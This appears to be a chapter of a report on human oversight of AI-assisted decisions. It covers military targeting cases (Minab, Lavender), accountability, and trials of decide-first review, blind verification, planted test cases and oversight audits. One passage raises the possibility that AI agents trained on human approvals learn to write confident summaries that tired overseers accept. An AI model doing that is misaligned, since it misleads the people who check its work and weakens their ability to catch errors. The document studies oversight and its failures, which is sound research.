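On 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets.

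The evidence about outdated data is fairly consistent. Military Times reports that people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures: somebody missed an analyst's note identifying the school, and computer systems did not exchange information. *Bloomberg* (2026), an account of Bloomberg's reporting in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, says that the Pentagon's internal inquiry also blamed late updates to satellite images and too much trust in AI.

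Reports disagree more about what the software did. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, saying that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets and that planners would have selected the Revolutionary Guard compound at Minab in advance. Both accounts could be true, because software can recommend a target from records that people failed to update. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry as of October.

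Nobody outside the military knows how long a reviewer spent on the site. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel and planners had chosen some targets long before. The pace could still have mattered. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that people may be unable to keep up with such systems. By the end of the first month, the number of targets had reached 13,000.

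More time would have helped a reviewer only if they could find something newer than the old record. Maven's coordinates came from that record, so comparing the two would have shown that they agreed. Separate evidence, such as the analyst's note or a recent satellite picture, could have exposed the mistake. The military apparently had the note, but whoever approved the strike either did not receive it or overlooked it.

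Palantir has since changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before recommending a target, Keating reports. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A program that flags any target with an old photograph could catch errors like this one with very little effort. But if the software rechecks a site against the same outdated database, it will confirm the error, and the officer may trust the recommendation more because it has passed an extra check.

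### Lavender

Israel's army has used a system called Lavender in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an account based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army approved its wide use after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time. Officers called their role a "rubber stamp", and one described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man.

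A check of that kind could catch only errors about the target's sex. The officer would notice if the software confused a fighter with his sister, but could not tell from a man's voice on the line that it had confused him with a male neighbour who had inherited his telephone.

The army denied this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

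These accounts disagree about how much time and what evidence the officers had, and outsiders cannot settle the question without records of how long each review took and how many targets officers rejected. But the explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer would not necessarily mean fewer wrongful deaths. If commanders accept a one-in-ten chance that a target is not a fighter, an analyst can study every file for an hour, apply the rule correctly and still approve many people who are not fighters. The responsibility would then lie mainly with whoever set the rule.

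### Who should answer for the mistake

Madeleine Elish's argument about the "moral crumple zone" explains why blame tends to fall on the operator. Designers, managers and software share control of a complex system, but courts, inquiries and newspapers still look for a person who did the wrong thing, and the operator is the easiest to find. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had relied on the panel.

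The F/A-18 shootdown fits her argument quite well. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The director's order caused the launch, but other people had designed a procedure in which the words for "prepare" also meant "fire". Reprimanding one officer would not have changed that procedure.

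Operators do not always take the blame. The Navy disciplined nobody for the Vincennes shootdown. In the Tornado case, the Ministry of Defence listed eight contributory factors, including the software's criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training and the aircraft's own transponder. It noted that the crew had followed the rules. The argument is also weaker when the operator had a real chance to prevent the harm. Whoever sought Angela Lipps's arrest had time to look for an alibi, so treating them as victims of the software would be too generous.

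A common reply to Elish is that removing the operator would be worse, because nobody would then be answerable. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar case against fully autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for an action that neither could predict or control, and pointless to blame the machine. Yet he thought a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths it causes. On this view, if there is an operator, even one with little control, somebody might still be responsible.

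This is compatible with Elish's complaint that organisations blame people for outcomes they could hardly have prevented. Keeping such a person at the console does not make the blame fair, and it can make it easier for everyone else to escape blame. EconoTimes reports that after Minab, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, that person can be questioned, but may know nothing about why the record was out of date.

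Sparrow's worry is strongest when a machine behaves in a way nobody could have foreseen, but few of the failures here were like that. Particular people chose the Patriot's criteria, decided how crews would train, and were responsible for keeping the record of the Minab compound up to date. An army could hold them accountable for those decisions whether or not an operator approves each shot. The Tornado inquiry shows how hard this is to do afterwards, since a list of eight factors can leave nobody responsible for any of them. An army would therefore have to name the person responsible for each part of the system before it is used, and give that person the authority to change it.

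## Tests of ways to keep the person's judgment independent

Most of the safeguards that researchers have tested change the point at which reviewers see the machine's answer or a colleague's, so that they form their own judgment first. An organisation can arrange this by redesigning a screen. Giving reviewers separate evidence usually takes more work, because somebody has to find it.

### Deciding first

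Under a decide-first procedure, the reviewer studies the case, records an answer, sees the system's recommendation, and then keeps or changes the answer. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. The drawback is that the reviewer has to decide every case twice.

Early results were encouraging for having people make their own estimate before seeing the software's. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to estimate the chance that a defendant would break the terms of release before trial (1,156 people) or that a borrower would default (732 people). Each estimate scored 1 − (prediction − outcome)², with the outcome set to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so higher scores were better. For defendants, people working alone averaged 0.750,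 those who saw the software's estimate from the start averaged 0.774, and those who made their own estimate before seeing it averaged 0.782. The software alone scored 0.803. The ranking was the same for loans.

Deciding first also reduced a racial gap. People tended to set the risk higher than the software did for Black defendants and lower for white ones. The gap was 2.3 percentage points when they saw the software's estimate right away and 0.6 when they decided first.

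But these people may have improved by becoming more like the software. Even their first estimates beat those of people who worked alone, apparently because they had learned from the software's answers to earlier cases. Across the experiment, the groups that agreed most often with the software scored best. Matching the software improves accuracy when the software is better than the people, but it makes them less likely to catch its mistakes.

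Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested how people respond to wrong advice from an AI. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI was right three times in four. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. On questions the AI got wrong, people answered correctly 49% of the time without it, 8% when they saw its suggestion at once and 27% in the three delaying designs. Those three designs did not differ significantly, so the study is weak evidence for deciding first in particular.

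The delays barely changed overall accuracy, which was 57% with them and 56% without. These averages imply that the delays raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when it was right. If those effects stayed the same, the delays would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points.

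### When the advice arrives anyway

Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on the RisCanvi screen. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. An imaginary AI agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the last. One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's assessment.

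In the last case, 66% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. The people who judged first lost much of their advantage after they saw it too.

| Answer with the AI's wrong assessment on screen | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 32 (43%) | 26 (34%) |
| "Medium" | 32 (43%) | 35 (46%) |
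| Same as the AI | 10 (14%) | 15 (20%) |

The remaining gap of nine points was not statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the true effect could be anything from a modest loss to a gain of about 25 points. The table also shows that few people followed the AI. Far more chose "medium", which counted as wrong because the statements pointed clearly one way.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. People rated guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements suggested innocence, those who judged first gave an average of 18, and those who had already seen the AI's wrong assessment gave 28. When the statements suggested guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. But with the advice on screen, 31% of the decide-first group and 30% of the other group were right in all three wrong-advice cases. Agudo and colleagues conclude that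 the wrong advice again cancelled the benefit of judging first. This is less certain than in the first experiment. People used the scale for their own judgments but three categories when they answered the AI, so nobody can count how many right answers they gave up.

Professionals did no better in a trial reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). The researchers recruited 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The physicians read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers had set its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half the physicians classified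 each recording themselves before seeing the AI's answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice made no difference overall, but in the last block the physicians who decided first scored 52%, while the others scored 65%. Their initial answers did not get worse, so they were giving up right answers after seeing the advice. Only 12.5% of all participants said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

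The safer conclusion from the last block is that deciding first did not help, rather than that it backfired. The gap was little more than one recording in ten. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the 95% interval runs from about two points in favour of deciding first to 27 points against it, although the difference in how the two groups changed over the four blocks was significant (p = 0.037). The researchers had also paired the sounds in the last block with pictures from other recordings, as an extra clue that something was wrong, and this may have confused people.

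### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring answers at different stages. Agudo and colleagues found a clear benefit in the answers people gave before they saw the advice. The benefit was uncertain or absent in the final answers, which are the ones that affect a defendant or a patient.

The quality of the advice also matters. Green and Chen's software was better than the people using it, so a procedure that helped them learn from it raised their scores. In the physicians' last block, the advice was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the advice matched every wrong first answer and contradicted every right one. A second look could therefore only lower the score.

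People's beliefs about the machine probably mattered too. A physician who is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time should yield when they disagree, for the same reason that an officer should defer to more accurate software. Schlicker and colleagues found that physicians' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which fits this reasoning.

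Over ten recordings, however, the same physician had good reason to become suspicious. If both accuracy figures were correct and the errors independent, she and the AI would disagree on about 22% of recordings. If the AI were always wrong, they would disagree on 80%. A decide-first procedure records these disagreements, and a simple counter could have raised the alarm when most of the physicians did not. This record may be a better reason to adopt the procedure than any effect on individual decisions.

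### Controlling what an examiner knows

In 2004 the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, as the source of a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings. A computer search had returned his print because it closely resembled the one from Madrid. Investigators later concluded that circular reasoning contributed to the mistake, because the examiners had let the features of Mayfield's print influence what they saw in the unclear print from Madrid.

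*Biased and Biasing* describes linear sequential unmasking, a procedure forensic scientists have for protecting an examiner's judgment from bias. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records what she sees before she looks at the suspect's print. She then receives any other relevant information, starting with the most objective and least suggestive, but never irrelevant details such as whether the suspect has confessed. The same order suits other evidence. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing a sample of the suspect's writing.

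The procedure controls the order in which the examiner sees information. Withholding the confession from the examiner also keeps the evidence separate. Otherwise, a jury could count the confession twice, once on its own and again through the examiner's opinion. The drawback is that someone else must read the file and decide what to release and when.

The underlying problem is well documented. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies of confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines. It also describes research in which fingerprint examiners who heard that a match had been wrong tended to abandon a match they had made themselves. These findings support the remedy only indirectly, because they do not show how many errors an examiner avoids by following the sequence.

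Police could use the same sequence in a retrospective face search. An investigator would note scars or the shape of an ear in the suspect's picture before opening the candidate list, and compare the faces before seeing any scores. This sequence would be much harder to use with live alerts, because the officer sees a pair of pictures only when the software has matched them. To hide the match, the system would have to mix in unmatched pairs, and the passer-by would be gone before the officer had worked through them.

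### Does a second reviewer add a second judgment?

The largest body of evidence on hiding a first opinion comes from breast cancer screening, where two people read each woman's mammograms. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1.1 million women in England. In about a third of cases, the computer hid the first reader's decision from the second.

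When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if that decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, hiding the decision made almost no difference. Second readers seem to have been influenced more by a decision to recall than by a decision not to, which is worrying for officers whose task always begins with an alert. Deference is especially harmful in this setting because a second reader who defers prevents the review by a third reader or a panel that a disagreement would trigger.

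Hiding the first reader's decision from the second appears to have little downside. For every 1,000 women, clinics that hid it had about two more disagreements to settle, two fewer recalls and no fewer cancers found. But the clinics chose for themselves whether to hide the decision. Even the first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, recalled fewer women at the clinics that hid it, so some of the difference must come from the clinics themselves.

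A second reviewer who doesn't know the first opinion can still make the same mistake. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that when one examiner has wrongly ruled out a true match, an independent examiner would contradict that decision 81% of the time and repeat it 19% of the time. The original examiners wrongly ruled out 8.8% of true matches, so if errors fell on cases at random, the second examiner would repeat only about 8.8% of them. The estimate is about twice that, presumably because some prints are likely to mislead any examiner.

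Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, want laboratories to abandon verification by examiners who know the first conclusion, because it tends to reinforce errors while looking like confirmation. They accept that researchers still need to find out how well blind verification works. Houston's forensic laboratory has used blind verification on selected firearms cases since 2015, one a month according to *Blind testing in firearms*. In eight of the first 40 cases, the two examiners reached different conclusions and discussed them, as *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports. They agreed in the end every time, which could mean that they settled on the better-supported conclusion or that one examiner gave way.

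A second reviewer catches fewer errors when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose software wrongly matches 100 pairs of faces, and each of two reviewers accepts 30. If their errors are independent, about nine pairs get past both. Now suppose that 20 of the pairs look so alike that both reviewers accept them, and that each reviewer independently accepts one in eight of the rest. Each still accepts 30, but about 21 get past both.

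Showing both reviewers the software's answer makes this worse because it pushes them toward the same conclusion. Their two signatures could then satisfy the AI Act's two-person rule while providing little more protection than one. Each reviewer may also assume that the other has checked properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) mapped who was responsible for what in an example of AI-assisted hiring and found a risk that responsibility would fall between the two designated overseers.

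### Planted test cases

Airport X-ray systems can insert a stored image of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener does not know when this will happen. If she reports a threat, the system notifies her that it was a test, and she checks the bag again without the false image. The system also notifies her if she misses it. Over time the airport learns what share of planted threats each screener finds, and the screener gets practice with objects she might otherwise never see. The results depend on the quality of the images, because a knife in an impossible position is too easy to spot, and so is one that screeners have seen many times.

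This measures whether a screener can find a threat, not whether she can overrule a machine. To test whether she can overrule it, the planted case must include wrong advice. An airport could project an explosive into a bag and leave off the software's warning mark, or put the mark on a harmless bag. A police force could add a look-alike with a high score to a candidate list that does not contain the culprit. Planting can show whether a person's errors are separate from the machine's, but it does not itself make anyone's judgment more independent.

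The planted mistakes should resemble the ones the system makes, because easy tests make people look better at catching mistakes than they are. Firearms examiners usually get 1% or less of the items wrong in a widely used commercial test. The president of the company that supplies it has acknowledged commercial pressure to make such tests easier. In 2023 the examiners had to decide whether four bullets came from a particular gun. None of them did, and one was obviously different. Scurich and Albright calculate that 19% of the answers about the other three were false matches.

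Examiners also knew they were taking that test. The Houston laboratory disguises its test cases as ordinary work. It spent a good deal on supplies at the start, but except in toxicology, preparing each year's samples costs much less than buying announced tests. Police using disguised tests would also have to prevent harm to the public, for example by revealing a planted alert as soon as an officer decides to stop somebody. An air-defence unit would have to disconnect its launchers during the test.

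Planting false alerts also changes how often officers see them. One planted per deployment would make false alerts more than fifteen times as common as they were in the Metropolitan Police's 2026 deployments. Officers would probably catch more of them, and might also reject more correct alerts. The measured catch rate would then apply only while the force kept planting them.

### Explanations, training and workload

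Trials of whether explanations help a reviewer spot bad advice have been mostly discouraging. Green and Chen found that listing the factors behind the software's estimate made no significant difference to accuracy. In the meal experiment, the group that gave only 8% right answers when the AI was wrong could see its explanation.

More fluent explanations may make people defer more to the AI. Digital Health Insights describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed pictures of skin lesions, some with only the AI's prediction and some with a written explanation from a language model. Laypeople were easily swayed when the AI's output sounded confident. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians are more likely to use an explanation to check their own thinking, but they too deferred strongly when they saw it before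 forming a view.

An explanation usually adds no separate evidence, because the machine produces it from the same data as the recommendation. It can still help if it mentions something the reviewer can check, as a summary of the inputs might have done in Allegheny County.

Training has a similar record. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial from Pakistan, compared physicians who received some wrong recommendations from a language model with others who received only correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. But all the physicians in the trial had been trained, so it cannot show whether training reduced the problem.

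Practice with feedback can even do harm. Green and Chen told one group what had actually happened after each estimate. This group's average score for defendants was 0.751, no better than that of people without any software. Each defendant either broke the terms or didn't, and people who saw these outcomes began to make all-or-nothing predictions. If the true risk is 30%, an estimate of 30% scores 0.79 on average, while an estimate of zero scores 0.70. Prison staff who learned only which inmates had reoffended could pick up the same habit.

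Workload limits have the least support. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work, but they did not test these measures. The trial that produced the English mammogram records tested a related idea. Two readers who go through a batch in the same order may both be tired by the last mammograms, so some pairs worked in different orders to separate their errors. This made no significant difference to the number of cancers they found. A limit on hours or cases might still work better.

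### Protecting the overseer or adding others

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing a machine erodes the skills the job requires. They extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which produce long records of their actions faster than anyone can read them. Users approve one request after another and gradually stop paying attention. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents could learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept.

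A study of colonoscopies in Poland gives this some support. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports that 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before they started using AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they later did without it. But something else may have changed between the two periods. And the doctors were using AI to help with their own work, which is not quite the same as supervising it. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that studies like this justify monitoring but do not establish how common or lasting the harm is.

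To keep people capable, Mitchell and colleagues propose that they regularly do the underlying task without AI and record their own view before seeing the agent's. The researchers also propose planting known errors and treating a missed one as a sign that someone needs a break or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could turn the scores into targets.

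Gaube and colleagues rely less on the person at the screen by dividing oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports, developers or safety officers look for patterns across many reports, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. A developer or safety officer would have had a good chance of noticing when the heart-sound AI and the physicians began to disagree most of the time.

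This is the stronger proposal for a machine that gradually gets worse, because the decline shows only across many cases. It helps much less with a rare and irreversible mistake. A safety officer who reviews a month of launches cannot save the aircraft that the battery shot down on the first day, so the crew's own skill still matters.

Extra layers can also depend on the same poor evidence. Operators decide which alerts the British Transport Police count as false, so an analyst who used those counts to check the operators would be checking the operators' opinions against the same opinions. Both proposals therefore need some cases with known answers.

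### A worked audit

Suppose a police force plants 200 of its system's past false matches among its officers' retrospective searches, and the officers reject 150, or 75%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) is about 69% to 81%. Planting is the only practical way to get a figure this precise, because at the rate of confirmed false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's 2026 deployments, the force would need more than ten years to collect 200 real ones.

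The interval assumes that each case is a separate test of the same ability, but officers differ. Suppose ten officers took 20 cases each, five of them caught everything, and the other five caught half. The total is still 150 out of 200. But if the force wants to know how officers like these would do in general, it has tested only ten people, and the interval widens to about 56% to 94%. The force would do better to test more officers with fewer cases each, and to look at individual results before deciding who should review matches.

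*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that agreement with an AI does not by itself show reliance on it, so the audit does not yet explain the 50 misses. The force could show the same 200 pairs to similar officers without telling them the software's answer. If those officers accepted ten, the software's answer would account for most of the misses, and hiding it until after the comparison might help. If they accepted 45, the main problem would be the difficulty of telling the faces apart, and the force would need separate evidence, such as a passport or proof of where the suspect was at the time.

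The force must also plant correct matches, because a test made up only of wrong ones cannot detect what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Two forces could each catch 150 of the 200 wrong matches but differ in how many correct ones they reject. If officers in one force reject 10 of 200 correct matches, their sensitivity (d-prime) is about 2.3. If officers in the other reject 150 of the 200, their sensitivity is zero, because they reject correct matches as often as wrong ones.

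If 50 in every 1,000 matches in real work are false, the careful force will reject about 38 false matches and 48 correct ones, while the other will reject about 38 false matches and more than 700 correct ones. Compared with accepting every match, the careful force's review is worthwhile if wrongly pursuing an innocent person is at least 1.3 times as bad as dropping a correct lead. For the other force's review to be worthwhile, it must be at least 19 times as bad.
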